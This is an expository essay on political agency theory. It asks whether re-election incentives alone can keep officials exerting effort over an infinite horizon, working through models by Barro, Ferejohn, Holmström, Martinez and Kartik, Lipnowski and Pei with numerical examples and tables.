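# Can career concerns alone keep officials working when each is eventually replaced?

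## The question and the basic model

Political agency theory, a branch of economics, treats public officials as agents and voters as their principals. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, calls one person accountable to another if he is obliged to act on the other's behalf and the other can punish or reward him for how he does it. Employees are accountable to employers in this sense, and chief executives to their boards. A board can pay a bonus or write a contract, but voters can often only keep the incumbent or replace him.

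Voters have to use this one instrument against two problems. The first is moral hazard. Voters cannot see how hard an official works, only results such as a budget or a crime rate, which depend partly on effort and partly on luck. The second is adverse selection. Voters cannot see whether the person they elected would work with nobody watching or only while his job depends on it. Duggan and Martinelli (2019), in *Electoral Accountability and Responsive Democracy*, call these problems hidden actions and hidden preferences. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, say re-election may help with both, since it may induce an official with other aims to serve the public and may let voters remove such officials.

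Every official eventually leaves, so the wish to stay in office may not keep any of them working for long. The question is whether it can do so over an infinite horizon, as officials come and go, and how much voters lose if it cannot.

### Barro, Ferejohn and the threat of removal

The formal literature starts with *The Control of Politicians* (Barro 1973). In its model, an official can overpay the suppliers of public services and get part of the overpayment back, for example through campaign contributions or the promise of a later job. A larger budget lets him take more, so he wants more public spending than his constituents do. Voters see how much he spends and re-elect him only if he stays under a ceiling.

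He can then either take as much as possible this term and lose his seat, or take less now and collect the full amount in a second and last term. With an interest rate of 5 per cent and elections every four years, a sum that arrives one term from now is worth about 0.82 of the same sum today. If his salary equals what he would earn in private life, he will give up at most 82 per cent of his possible gains this term in order to stay. Even if voters set the ceiling as low as they can, they must therefore leave him about 18 per cent. Elections every two years would reduce this to just under 10 per cent. These shares are the same however many further terms he hopes to serve, as long as there is at least one. In his last term, voters have no control over him, so he takes everything he can.

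*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) drops Barro's assumption that voters can observe what the official does. The official privately learns how favourable circumstances are and then chooses his effort. Voters see only the product of circumstances and effort, and re-elect him if it reaches a threshold.

Ferejohn also assumed that all politicians have the same preferences and abilities. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, a comment that corrects an error in Ferejohn's mathematics, explain why this makes the voter indifferent between following her own rule and breaking it. On election day the incumbent's performance is already past, a replacement would be no better, and no official will behave differently later because of how this vote went. Maskin and Tirole observe that discipline in such models depends on indifferent voters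 choosing in one particular way. That is a weak basis for accountability. Voters have a better reason to look at the record if politicians differ in preferences or ability, because a bad result is then evidence about the incumbent.

### What "career concerns alone" leaves out

Career concerns are incentives that arise only because an official's performance today affects his future in office or his later rewards. Asking whether they alone can keep officials working means setting aside some other methods that might work better.

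Pay for performance is the obvious way to keep officials working. Barro, taking up an idea of Gary Becker and George Stigler, considered a pension that an official would receive only after an adequate final term. He thought political parties might achieve something similar by finding appointments for former officeholders. Such a pension is in effect a performance contract. With career concerns alone, office has a fixed value and results affect only whether the official keeps it.

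The basic model also excludes binding promises by candidates or voters. Barro noted that his conclusions would change if campaign promises bound candidates as legal contracts do. Ferejohn insisted that voters cannot commit themselves in advance to a vote that they will find unattractive at the election. An official can therefore disregard any threat that a future voter would not want to carry out.

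The remaining exclusion is the most significant, because voters who could coordinate across elections might do very well even without contracts. *Making Elections Work* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2022) gives conditions under which voters facing both hidden effort and hidden types come arbitrarily close to their best possible payoff. But *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) points out that this result requires politicians and a voter who are all almost perfectly patient, and elaborate punishments that hold together because one lapse would end the good arrangement for ever. *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard* (Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos, 2022) derives a different optimal plan, in which the incentives that voters offer shift over a politician's career and first-term politicians are among the most vulnerable and the hardest-working. Both schemes require voters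 at each election to follow a plan that spans many elections. Millions of voters may not manage that, and no single voter has much reason to try.

### The model

Much of the earlier work on selecting good officials covers only two periods or allows only two terms, so we can learn little from it about the long run. Kartik and colleagues built their model to fill that gap.

One politician holds office in each period. From the second period on, a voter starts each period by looking at the incumbent's past results and either keeps him or replaces him with a newcomer from an endless pool. The officeholder then works or shirks, which the voter can't see. Working may mean providing public services well, and shirking can include corruption or pork-barrel spending as well as idleness. The public then sees a signal, either Pass or Fail. Work produces a Pass with probability p, and shirking produces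 a Fail with the same probability, where p is between one half and 1. If p is 0.9, an official who works still gets a Fail one time in ten, and one who shirks gets a Pass equally often. Kartik and colleagues allow any finite number of signals, but two are enough to show how the model works.

A share π0 of the pool consists of good types, who always work. The rest are opportunists, who value office and dislike effort. An opportunist's payoffs are:

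- 1 in a period when he holds office and shirks;
- 1 − κ in a period when he holds office and works;
- 0 in every period after he has left, since he can never return.

The effort cost κ is thus a share of what a period in office is worth to him, and he weights next period's payoff by δ relative to this period's. The voter receives 1 if the official works and 0 if he shirks, and loses c whenever she replaces someone. Kartik and colleagues keep c below both π0 and 1 − π0, so that c alone never rules out replacement.

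The voter is short-lived, meaning she cares only about the current period. Taken literally, this means a new voter arrives each period. The more natural reading is a large electorate whose members each back whoever looks better now, because none of them expects to decide the outcome. The assumption matters because Kartik and colleagues could not establish whether all their conclusions hold with a single patient voter instead.

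What the voter wants to know is how likely the incumbent is to work. Write π for his reputation, the probability she gives to his being a good type, and σ for the chance that an opportunist with his record would work. The effort she expects is then

π + (1 − π)σ.

For a newcomer, this expression gives the outside option, u0. She keeps the incumbent if she expects more from him than u0 − c, replaces him if she expects less, and may do either if the two are equal. If opportunist newcomers work half the time and π0 = 0.2, then u0 = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. With c = 0.05, an incumbent's expected effort must be at least 0.55 for her to keep him.

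In equilibrium, everyone does the best they can, given correct expectations about what the others will do. At each point in his career, an opportunist weighs the burden of effort against the better chance it gives him of staying in office. The voter makes the comparison described above and revises reputations by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Kartik and colleagues add the restriction that behaviour may depend only on the incumbent's own record of Passes and Fails. The date and the fate of his predecessors make no difference, so any two opportunists with the same record act alike and are treated alike. They reason that replacing an official means starting afresh, so voters always have the same outside option. If voters could punish a newcomer for his predecessor's failures, coordination across elections would again be possible. Political economists have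 commonly used the restriction since Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram's work of 1993, and it still allows an official's treatment to change considerably over his career.

### How voters learn from results

Suppose that one newcomer in five is a good type (π0 = 0.2), that p = 0.9, and that opportunists always shirk. A good type produces a Pass with probability 0.9 and an opportunist with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, an incumbent's reputation after his first signal is

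after a Pass: (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

after a Fail: (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.03

Each Pass multiplies the odds that he is a good type by nine, and each Fail divides them by nine. Two Passes in a row would raise his reputation from 0.2 to about 0.95, while a Pass followed by a Fail would return it to 0.2.

The size of these movements depends on what voters think opportunists do. If opportunists work too, both types are equally likely to get a Pass, and the formula becomes 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.72) = 0.2, the same as before the Pass.

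| Chance that an opportunist works | Reputation after a Pass | Reputation after a Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

This is a problem for the hope that reputation will discipline officials. In the top row, opportunists always shirk, and newcomers offer expected effort of only 0.2. If replacement costs little, voters therefore keep an incumbent after a Pass and dismiss him after a Fail. An opportunist who works raises his chance of a Pass from 0.1 to 0.9, and a Pass brings at least one more period in office, worth at least 1. With δ = 0.9, working therefore gains him at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If κ is below that, he will want to work, which contradicts the assumption that opportunists always shirk. But if they all work, as in the bottom row, a good record no longer distinguishes anyone, so voters lose their reason for rewarding it.

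The same reasoning rules out an equilibrium in which voters dismiss every incumbent and no opportunist ever works. If opportunists never worked, a Pass would be good evidence about type, and no voter would dismiss an incumbent with a better reputation than a newcomer's.

### Three ways of leaving office

That each official eventually goes does not settle whether he has a reason to work in the meantime. It depends on how he goes.

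Suppose voters dismiss an official at his first Fail. If p = 0.9, an official who always works lasts ten periods on average before bad luck ends his tenure. In each period, effort raises his chance of surviving the next vote from 0.1 to 0.9, so he has a reason to work even though he is certain to be removed eventually.

An official may also die, fall ill or retire at a date nobody can predict. Kartik and colleagues show that if he survives each period with probability ρ, he behaves as though his discount factor were δρ instead of δ. For example, if δ = 0.9, voters would never remove him and he faces no risk of forced exit, then all his future periods in office, worth 1 each, are together worth 9 to him now. A 5 per cent risk of exit each period lowers his effective discount factor to 0.855 and the value of that future to about 5.9. Threats affect him less because he has less to lose. But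 he has the same amount to lose in every period he serves, so his incentives do not weaken as his career goes on.

A known last term is much more damaging than a random exit. Give the same official a limit of twenty periods, which is also the average career under the 5 per cent risk. His future in office is worth about 7.8 at the outset, more than under the random exit, but it shrinks to 0.9 in the next-to-last period and to nothing in the last. In that last period an opportunist shirks however small κ is. Ferejohn argued that voters who foresee a last term they cannot control will refuse to grant it, so that the term before becomes the last in effect, and the reasoning repeats until no control remains. He chose an infinite horizon to avoid this, and suggested thinking of the competitors as parties, which outlive their officeholders and can discipline them from within. His argument concerns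 politicians who are all alike, and voters who thought they had found a good type might well grant him a last term. Even so, *The Political Economy of Dynamic Elections*, a survey by Duggan and Martinelli (2017), reports that term limits weaken the responsiveness to voters that repeated elections otherwise produce.

### Full effort, eventual full effort and the first best

An equilibrium has full effort if every incumbent, opportunists included, works in every period from the start. It has eventual full effort if, with probability one, there comes a date after which every incumbent works in every period. That date depends on chance, and voters may not notice when it has come. Because the definition concerns only the long run, effort that becomes permanent only after a thousand periods would satisfy it. Eventual full effort can arise either because opportunists settle into working or because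 a good type takes office and never leaves.

The first best is the welfare voters would have if officials always worked and nobody ever paid a replacement cost, a payoff of 1 in every period. Welfare can fall short of this even when officials always work, because voters may have to dismiss officials occasionally to keep the threat of dismissal credible, at a cost of c each time.

The same δ, κ and p may permit several equilibria, some good for voters and some bad. A proof that some equilibrium has full effort shows that voters and officials could arrive at full effort if they came to expect it of each other, but showing that they will requires a proof that every equilibrium has full effort.

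Economists have given four main answers. The first is that incentives fade, because voters come to know an official as his record lengthens, and another result then changes their opinion too little to be worth the effort. The second is that a performance test is enough. If voters dismiss anyone who falls short of a standard, the threat of dismissal can keep each successive official working, even though bad luck eventually leads to each one's removal. The third relies on selection, with voters replacing opportunists until a good type takes office and stays. Most recently, Kartik and colleagues have found that the outcome depends on how strong incentives can be made. If the threat of removal could keep an opportunist always working, full effort is possible but not assured; if it could not, full effort is certain eventually.

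## Career incentives fade as ability becomes known

The idea that career incentives fade comes from research on company managers. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, asked how large corporations can work when their managers don't own them and their shareholders hold shares in too many firms to watch any one closely. He argued that the labour market gives managers a reason to work. A manager whose firm does badly may lose nothing this year, but employers see the result, think less of his talents and offer him less in future. Fama called this "full ex post settling up", meaning that a manager who shirks earns lower wages later. If it works, firms do not need contracts that tie pay to results.

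Fama gave three conditions for career incentives to work. Managers' talents and tastes must be uncertain and liable to change, employers must draw sensible conclusions from past performance, and the resulting changes in pay must be large enough to matter. He admitted that the last condition "amounts to assuming the desired result", so he supported it with an example. In it, a manager's productivity drifts at random, his output is his productivity plus luck, the interest rate is zero, and each period he earns the best current estimate of his productivity. If his output falls one unit short, each later wage drops by part of a unit, and over an endless career these drops add up to exactly one unit.

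Fama noted that managers with few working years left escape part of the later penalty for poor work. He also thought the incentive could be too strong. For example, young economists can easily imagine that the quality of an article will affect their careers by more than it is worth to the publisher. One case that turned out to be important is when productivity varies around a fixed average. Fama set it aside in a footnote because employers would in time know that average almost perfectly.

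### Why managers work when nobody is fooled

Bengt Holmström's reply to Fama first appeared in 1982, in a volume of essays, and a journal republished it in 1999. In his model a manager's output in period t is

y = η + a + ε,

where η is his ability, a his effort and ε luck. Nobody knows η, not even the manager. Everyone starts with the same estimate of it and revises that estimate as results come in. Employers compete for him, so at the start of each period he receives a wage equal to the output they expect, which is his estimated ability plus the effort they think he will make.

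The manager is paid before he works, so he would do nothing if he had only one period. In a longer career, he works only because his ability is uncertain. If everyone knew it, employers would learn nothing from his results about his future output, and he would again do nothing.

Suppose employers put an official's ability at 10 and expect effort of 1.5. If he makes that effort, he produces 11.5 on average. They subtract 1.5 and still put his ability at 10, so working hasn't improved his reputation. If he makes an effort of only 0.5, he produces 10.5 on average. Employers can't see his effort, so they still subtract 1.5 and take the result as a sign that his ability is 9. His future wages fall. He therefore has to make the effort they expect just to avoid looking less able than he is, a situation Holmström compared to a rat race.

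Effort costs the manager g(a), and each extra unit costs more than the last. Since a unit of effort adds one unit of output, effort is efficient when its marginal cost, g′(a), equals 1. The manager instead works until g′(a) equals the present value of what one more unit of effort adds to his future wages. He works too little if that return is below 1 and too hard if it is above 1. When g(a) = a²/2, the marginal cost equals a, so his effort equals the return.

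### What happens if ability never changes

Statisticians measure how much is known about a quantity by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Let h₁ be the precision of the initial estimate of ability and hε the precision of a single result. If ability is fixed, each result adds hε, so at the start of period t the precision is

hₜ = h₁ + (t − 1)hε.

An extra unit of output in period t raises the estimate of ability at the start of a later period s by hε/hₛ. The return to effort in period t is therefore

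δ·hε/hₜ₊₁ + δ²·hε/hₜ₊₂ + δ³·hε/hₜ₊₃ + …

Every hₛ in this sum is larger for an older manager, so the return falls each period and approaches zero. If the initial estimate is as precise as one result and δ = 0.9, the return in period 1 is 0.9/2 + 0.81/3 + 0.729/4 + …, or about 1.56. In period 10 it is 0.9/11 + 0.81/12 + …, or about 0.53. In this example, the manager works too hard for the first three periods and too little after that.

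Two managers with the same tenure make the same effort, even if their records differ. A run of good luck raises a manager's wage but doesn't change his effort, because employers learn as much from good results as from bad ones.

Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected the published derivation without overturning its conclusions. Holmström's formula for fixed ability started the sum one period too early, as though today's effort could raise a wage that the employer has already set. In the example, his uncorrected formula would give 2.56 and 0.63. Heinsalu also added the assumptions that the marginal cost of effort starts at zero, is positive for any effort above zero, and rises without limit. If the first few units of effort had no marginal cost, a manager would keep supplying them even when he had nothing to gain.

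### Ability that keeps changing

Incentives can last if employers always have something new to learn about ability. Holmström therefore let ability change by a random amount each period, as it might when a job starts to require different skills. Old results then become less relevant. The precision of employers' estimates settles at the level where each new result removes as much uncertainty as the latest change in ability added, instead of growing without limit.

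Write r for the variance of the ability shocks divided by the variance of the noise in output. Once precision has settled, employers form each new estimate by giving weight μ to the old one and 1 − μ to the latest result, where

μ = 1 + r/2 − √(r + r²/4).

An extra unit of effort then raises the next estimate by 1 − μ, the one after by (1 − μ)μ, the one after that by (1 − μ)μ², and so on. Discounting these gains and adding them up gives the manager's condition:

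g′(a) = δ(1 − μ)/(1 − δμ).

If δ = 1, the right-hand side is 1 for any μ, which is Fama's result. The manager eventually receives the full value of his effort, and without discounting he doesn't mind waiting. For any lower δ he works too little, and he works less the longer the wait. If ability shocks are as large as the noise (r = 1), μ is about 0.38 and most of the reward arrives in the next period, so at δ = 0.9 the return is about 0.85. If r = 0.01, μ is about 0.90 and less than a tenth of the reward arrives in the next period, so the return falls to 0.46.

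A 5 per cent risk of forced exit each period lowers the effective discount factor to 0.855, which reduces the two returns to about 0.78 and 0.36.

A newcomer does not start at these long-run levels, because employers usually know less about him than about someone with a long record. The table again assumes that δ = 0.9 and that the initial estimate is as precise as one result.

| Period in the job | Fixed ability | Slowly changing ability (r = 0.01) | Fast-changing ability (r = 1) |
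|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.45 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Long run | 0 | 0.46 | 0.85 |

Over the first ten periods, effort is about the same whether ability is fixed or changes slowly, so a study of short careers could not easily distinguish the two cases. In the long run, effort dies out if ability is fixed but continues if ability keeps changing. In the last column, effort rises with tenure because employers' initial estimate of ability is more precise than the estimates they can maintain once ability starts to change.

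Efficiency at δ = 1 is a fragile result. Heinsalu notes that a manager who does not discount has infinite lifetime pay whatever he does, so the model does not strictly determine which effort he prefers, although the formula still gives a finite answer. If ability is also fixed, the formula fails too, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no finite sum. Holmström himself cautioned that his result requires effort and ability to add together. If output is effort multiplied by ability, people with a high reputation work too hard and people with a low one work too little. He also noted that his managers are indifferent to risk, while real ones would want contracts that protect them from bad luck.

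### From wages to votes

Elected officials either win another term or lose, rather than getting a raise after a good year, and this changes which of them have a reason to work.

Persson and Tabellini's 2000 textbook includes a political version of the career-concerns model, in which officials can divert resources to less useful purposes and voters judge their ability from results. According to *Do Elections Always Motivate Incumbents?* (Le Borgne and Lockwood, 2000), that model leaves out luck, so an official learns his ability exactly from his first period in office, as do voters who correctly anticipate his behaviour. *Reputational Dynamics and Political Careers* (Ashworth, 2005) applied a framework with hidden effort and ability unknown to everyone to whole political careers. Blumenthal and Nunnari (2026), in *Reciprocity and Democratic Accountability*, build on this framework by adding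 voters who want competent officials but also reward conduct they consider fair. Such voters would have a reason to respond to an official's conduct even if they had nothing left to learn about his ability.

Martinez, in *A Theory of Political Cycles*, shows most clearly what changes when votes replace wages. Output is again ability plus effort plus luck, ability drifts, and there is an election every two periods. Voters re-elect an incumbent if they think he is abler than the average newcomer. Martinez sets the size of the ability shocks so that voters' estimates are equally precise at every stage of a career. Tenure alone therefore has no effect on incentives, which rules out the fading in Holmström's model with fixed ability.

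Incentives still vary a great deal, because effort is worth making only if it might change the result of the election. In the simplest version, with one election, the return to effort just before the vote is the discounted value of winning times the likelihood that performance will land right at the voters' cutoff. An official whom voters consider average is close to that cutoff. If voters think an official is much better or worse than average, effort is unlikely to change the result. If abilities among newcomers vary as much as luck does, an official whose estimated ability is one standard deviation above or below the average has about 37 per cent of the incentive of an average one. At two standard deviations, the figure is less than 2 per cent.

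Martinez's popular incumbents slacken for a different reason than Holmström's older managers, whose new results hardly change what employers think of them. Voters' opinions of these incumbents move as easily as before but are unlikely to fall far enough for them to lose the election. Voters keep incumbents who look able, so popular incumbents accumulate. In a simulation with repeated elections, incumbents won 50 per cent of the time after one term, 75 per cent after two, 83 per cent after three and 95 per cent after ten.

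Voters may even do better with a less able newcomer. In one of Martinez's examples, winning is worth 200, effort a costs a⁵, and voters choose a newcomer with an estimated ability of 0 over an incumbent with an estimate of 0.6. If neither reputation changed before the next election, the newcomer's effort in the final period would be about 2.3 and the incumbent's about 1.2, a difference larger than the incumbent's lead in ability. Martinez has to assume weaker incentives so that voters always prefer the abler candidate.

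Martinez's main subject is the timing of effort within a term. In the one-election version, a new official of average reputation works less in the first period than he would in the second if his reputation were still average. Early on he knows that his reputation will probably rise or fall from the average, and that effort will then be worth less to him. So he waits to see whether the election will be close. Earlier theories explained why effort rises before elections by assuming that only performance just before an election could affect the vote, but Martinez gets this pattern even when voters consider the whole term.

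If officials slacken over their careers, that alone does not show that the cause is voters learning their ability. In Acharya and colleagues' model, effort under the optimal plan also tends to decline with tenure, even though there is no unknown ability for voters to learn about. Good performance makes an official more electorally secure, and he works less as his security increases.

### When effort hides ability

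*Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) shows that more effort from officials, though it benefits voters, can also make it harder for them to choose good officials. Voters learn about ability because able and less able officials produce different results. In Holmström's model, effort does not change the size of that difference, because effort and ability add together. But in some jobs hard work makes up for a lack of talent. For example, an official on good terms with the civil service can rely on it to carry out his policies, whereas one on bad terms has to supervise it closely. The more both officials supervise it, the more alike their results become.

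In the numerical example of Ashworth and colleagues, 60 per cent of politicians are of high ability and there are two periods with an election in between. Average output depends on ability and effort as follows:

| Effort | Low ability | High ability |
|---|---|---|
| High | 38 | 39 |
| Medium | 35 | 37 |
| None | 0 | 36 |

No election follows the second period, so nobody works in it, and ability then matters a great deal. If office is worth 5 a period, first-period officials make a medium effort. If it is worth 10, they make a high effort, which raises average first-period output from 36.2 to 38.6. But the higher effort also narrows the gap between the two types from 2 to 1, so voters make more mistakes. The chance that a high-ability politician holds office in the second period falls from about 76 to 69 per cent, and total output over the two periods falls from about 63.69 to 63.51.

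The loss is small, and it depends on how badly a low-ability official does when he doesn't try. It cannot occur if effort and ability reinforce each other, because harder work then also reveals more about ability. It also doesn't occur if almost all politicians are of the same type, since voters then have little to gain from choosing between them. The example ends after two periods, so it omits a possible benefit of slower learning. In a longer career, an official whose ability remains uncertain would still have a reason to work.

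Ashworth and colleagues also find that identical institutions can produce different levels of effort. Voters judge results by a standard that depends on how hard they think officials are working, and that standard affects how much officials gain from working. Two countries with the same electoral rules could therefore settle into different expectations and different levels of effort.

Le Borgne and Lockwood study a case in which effort and ability reinforce each other, and find that elections can reduce effort. In their model, a project's chance of success is effort multiplied by ability, and the official himself cares about success. Working hard in the first period teaches him more about his own ability, which helps him decide how hard to work in the second. That knowledge is less useful to an official who may lose the election. If this reduces his effort more than his wish to win raises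 it, he works less than he would if he were sure of the job for both periods. Voters may still prefer elections because they can remove an official after a failure.

Career concerns can also direct effort to the wrong things. Bonfiglioli and Gancia, in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, find that incumbents who want to look able invest too little in costly policies whose benefits come later. They also find that greater uncertainty makes politicians less short-sighted and may leave society better off, whereas in Holmström's model noisier results only weaken the incentive to work.

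### Newcomers restart the uncertainty

Holmström modeled one manager over an endless career, but in public office voters have to start learning again whenever a new official takes over. Each newcomer starts in the first row of the table of returns, where the incentive to work is strongest if ability is fixed or changes slowly. In Martinez's model, the newcomer also starts with an average reputation, and effort is most likely to decide the election at that point.

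Turnover can therefore sustain effort even if each official's ability is fixed. Suppose officials have the same incentives as Holmström's managers, with δ = 0.9, a disutility of effort of a²/2, and an initial estimate of ability as precise as one result. After each period, an official leaves with a fixed probability, regardless of his performance, and a newcomer takes over.

| Chance of leaving each period | Effort in the first period of a career | Average effort in the long run |
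|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.56 | 0 |
| 1% | 1.49 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 1.26 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.26 |

A higher chance of leaving reduces effort at every stage of a career, because officials expect less time to enjoy the reputation they are building. But it also means that more of the people in office are newcomers, who work hardest. The second effect is larger at first, so average effort rises with the chance of leaving until that chance reaches about one in eight, and then falls. Even at its peak, average effort is less than half the efficient level of 1.

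But voters keep officials whose records look good, so turnover slows among the people whose incentives have faded. If ability never changes and nobody has to leave, voters will eventually find someone so able that his record never again gives them a reason to prefer a newcomer, and turnover will stop. As they learn more about his ability, his effort shrinks towards zero. They may still be right to keep him, because a newcomer would work harder but would probably be much less able. By contrast, in Kartik and colleagues' model, where officials know their own type and voters care only about effort, an official who had stopped working would have nothing else to offer voters.

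## A performance test can keep every official working

Holmström's managers work less hard over time because employers have less and less to learn about them. An incentive that doesn't depend on learning need not fade. Voters could set a test, keep any incumbent who passes and remove any who fails, regardless of how long he has served or what they think of his character. An official would then have as much to lose from failing in his twentieth period as in his first.

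### Ferejohn's standard

Voters apply a test of this kind in Ferejohn's model. Performance is effort multiplied by circumstances, θ, which only the incumbent sees, so he needs an effort of K/θ to meet a standard of K. He makes exactly that effort if he values his future in office more than avoiding the effort, and otherwise he makes none. He never exceeds the standard, because doing better gains him nothing. If voters set K too high, he gives up except in the best circumstances and takes what he can from his present term. If they set it too low, he keeps his seat with little effort.

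Ferejohn concluded that voters should use the same standard at every election. Gieczewski and Li traced this conclusion to the error they corrected, which was overlooking that the standards an official will face later affect how much he wants to stay in office now. Easier elections later make office more valuable, so voters can get more effort from him early in his career. In one example, each unit of effort is equally burdensome and θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Ferejohn's constant standard would give the incumbent a 50 per cent chance of re-election every time. Under the best sequence of standards, his chance starts at 50 per cent and climbs to about 68 per cent. If δ = 0.9, the constant standard would be about 0.52 times the value of a period in office, while the best standard starts above that and falls towards 0.40.

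Voters also have to use the same test. Ferejohn found that when voters have different interests and each group judges the incumbent by what it has received, he can exploit their divisions and largely escape control. Voters keep control if they all judge him by an overall measure of performance, such as the state of the national economy.

In Ferejohn's model, officials can always work a little harder, so there is no point at which they are doing everything voters could want. In Kartik and colleagues' model, officials either work or shirk, which makes it possible to calculate exactly when a test will keep them working all the time.

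### How strong the threat has to be

Suppose voters keep an official after each Pass and remove him at his first Fail. Write v for what office is worth to an opportunist who always works, expressed as an average per period. The average gives the current period a weight of 1 − δ and the future a weight of δ, so that holding office for ever without working would be worth exactly 1. An official who works receives 1 − κ now, and with probability p he still has a job worth v in the next period. So

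v = (1 − δ)(1 − κ) + δpv,

which gives

v = (1 − δ)(1 − κ)/(1 − δp).

If he shirks for one period, he saves κ, but his chance of surviving the next vote falls from p to 1 − p. Working is at least as good for him if

δ(2p − 1)v ≥ (1 − δ)κ.

The left-hand side is the improvement in his chance of survival multiplied by the discounted value of the job, and the right-hand side is the cost of the effort. Substituting for v and rearranging gives the full-effort condition for two signals, as Kartik and colleagues state it:

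δ ≥ κ / (p − (1 − p)(1 − κ)).

An official will keep working if he can't gain by shirking for a single period. He faces the same choice in every period he serves, so if he can't gain by shirking once, he can't gain by shirking for several periods either.

With p = 0.9 and κ = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.3/0.83, or about 0.36, and almost any official is that patient. With p = 0.6 and κ = 0.5, it is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. Since δ cannot exceed 1, no official is patient enough. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which the test works.

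| Effort cost (κ) | p = 0.6 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | impossible | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | impossible | impossible | 0.80 |

In the impossible cases, even a very patient official prefers to shirk, because signals are so poor that effort does not lengthen his career enough to be worthwhile. At p = 0.6, an official who always works lasts 2.5 periods on average, while one who always shirks lasts 1.67. If κ = 0.5, a period of work is worth half a period of idleness, so even without discounting, the longer career is worth only 1.25 idle periods, less than the 1.67 he would get by shirking.

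Near the boundary, a small risk of forced exit can be enough to stop an official from working. With p = 0.6 and κ = 0.3, an official with a discount factor of 0.95 would work. A 5 per cent risk of forced exit each period would reduce his effective discount factor to about 0.90, and he would stop working.

### Everyone works and everyone is removed

When the condition holds, there is an equilibrium with full effort. In it, opportunists behave like good types, so voters learn nothing from anyone's results and an incumbent's reputation stays at π0 for his whole career.

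No official keeps his job for good, though. At p = 0.9, where a hard-working official lasts ten periods on average, only about 12 per cent of officials serve more than twenty. Good types leave at the same rate as opportunists, and every dismissal results from bad luck, since nobody has shirked. An observer who saw voters dismiss one incumbent after another might wrongly conclude that the country's politicians were unusually lazy.

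Career concerns can thus sustain effort over an infinite horizon if working lengthens each official's career enough to justify the effort. They may still fail, because the same condition also permits a worse equilibrium in which some newcomers shirk.

Neither π0 nor c appears in the condition. Kartik and colleagues note that full effort is possible even if every politician is an opportunist, but then there is always another equilibrium in which incumbents never work. Adding a third type, officials who shirk whatever the incentives, makes full effort harder to sustain. An unlucky run of results could convince voters that a working opportunist was this type, and they would want to remove him whatever he did next, so he would have less reason to work before then.

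### More than two results

Real voters see more than Pass and Fail. Write f₁(s) for the chance of a signal s when the official works and f₀(s) for its chance when he shirks, and let v(s) be the value of the future that voters give him after that signal. Kartik and colleagues' general condition is that there are some non-negative values v(s) for which

(1 − δ)(1 − κ) + δ Σ f₁(s)v(s) ≥ (1 − δ) + δ Σ f₀(s)v(s)

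and

(1 − δ)(1 − κ) + δ Σ f₁(s)v(s) ≥ v(s) for every s.

The first inequality makes working at least as good as shirking. The second must hold because the best reward voters can offer an official for any result is to let him keep the job, and the left-hand side is what the job is worth to him.

If any scheme can make an official always work, a simple cutoff can too, so voters do not need elaborate schemes in which, say, an average result brings a 60 per cent chance of staying. With a cutoff, voters rank results by f₁(s)/f₀(s), which measures how strongly each result indicates that the official worked, and remove him if his result falls below a fixed point in the ranking.

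The proof starts with any reward scheme and simplifies it. Moving rewards from results that suggest shirking to results that suggest work, while keeping the total the same for an official who works, makes shirking less attractive. Repeating this leaves full reward above some point, none below it and perhaps a partial reward at that point. Because both inequalities are linear in the rewards, voters can then round the partial reward either up or down without losing the official's effort. The resulting test is the same in every period and ignores his earlier record.

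The cutoff may be more lenient than one would expect. Consider three possible results:

| Result | Chance if he works | Chance if he shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Middling | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Bad | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A middling result is mild evidence of shirking. If voters let it pass, effort raises the official's chance of survival by 40 percentage points, compared with 50 under a strict test that only good results pass. But a working official lasts ten periods on average under the lenient test, compared with two and a half under the strict one, so he has more to lose by shirking. When effort is a small burden (κ = 0.1), officials work if their discount factor is at least 0.20 under the strict test or 0.22 under the lenient one. When effort is a large burden (κ = 0.5), the minimums are 0.91 and 0.77, so voters who insist on good results every time fail to motivate officials with discount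 factors between 0.77 and 0.91, who would work under the lenient test.

### When a simple test is too weak

A constant test ignores everything an official did before the current period. Voters with longer memories can sometimes get more out of him, and Acharya and colleagues work out the best such voters can do in a simplified version of Ferejohn's model. In each period, circumstances are good with probability μ, and only the official knows whether they are. If they are bad, he fails whatever he does. If they are good, his result equals his effort, which ranges from 0 to 1. Let κ again be the cost of full effort relative to the value of office, although here it may exceed 1.

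A simple test gives these voters the first best if δ ≥ κ. This condition matches the two-signal condition when p = 1. It does not depend on μ because two effects of bad circumstances cancel out. They shorten an official's career, but they also spare him effort, since he can see that trying would be pointless.

If δ is below κ, a simple test can obtain an effort of at most δ/κ in good circumstances, which is about 94 per cent of full effort when δ = 0.85 and κ = 0.9. Acharya and colleagues show that voters can do better by rewarding success with greater security later. Each official has a standing, u, the average per-period value of his remaining career. A newcomer starts at 1 − δ, the value of a single idle period in office followed by dismissal. Success raises his standing and failure lowers it. If a failure would take it below 1 − δ, voters remove him or, with some probability, let him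 start again at the newcomer's level.

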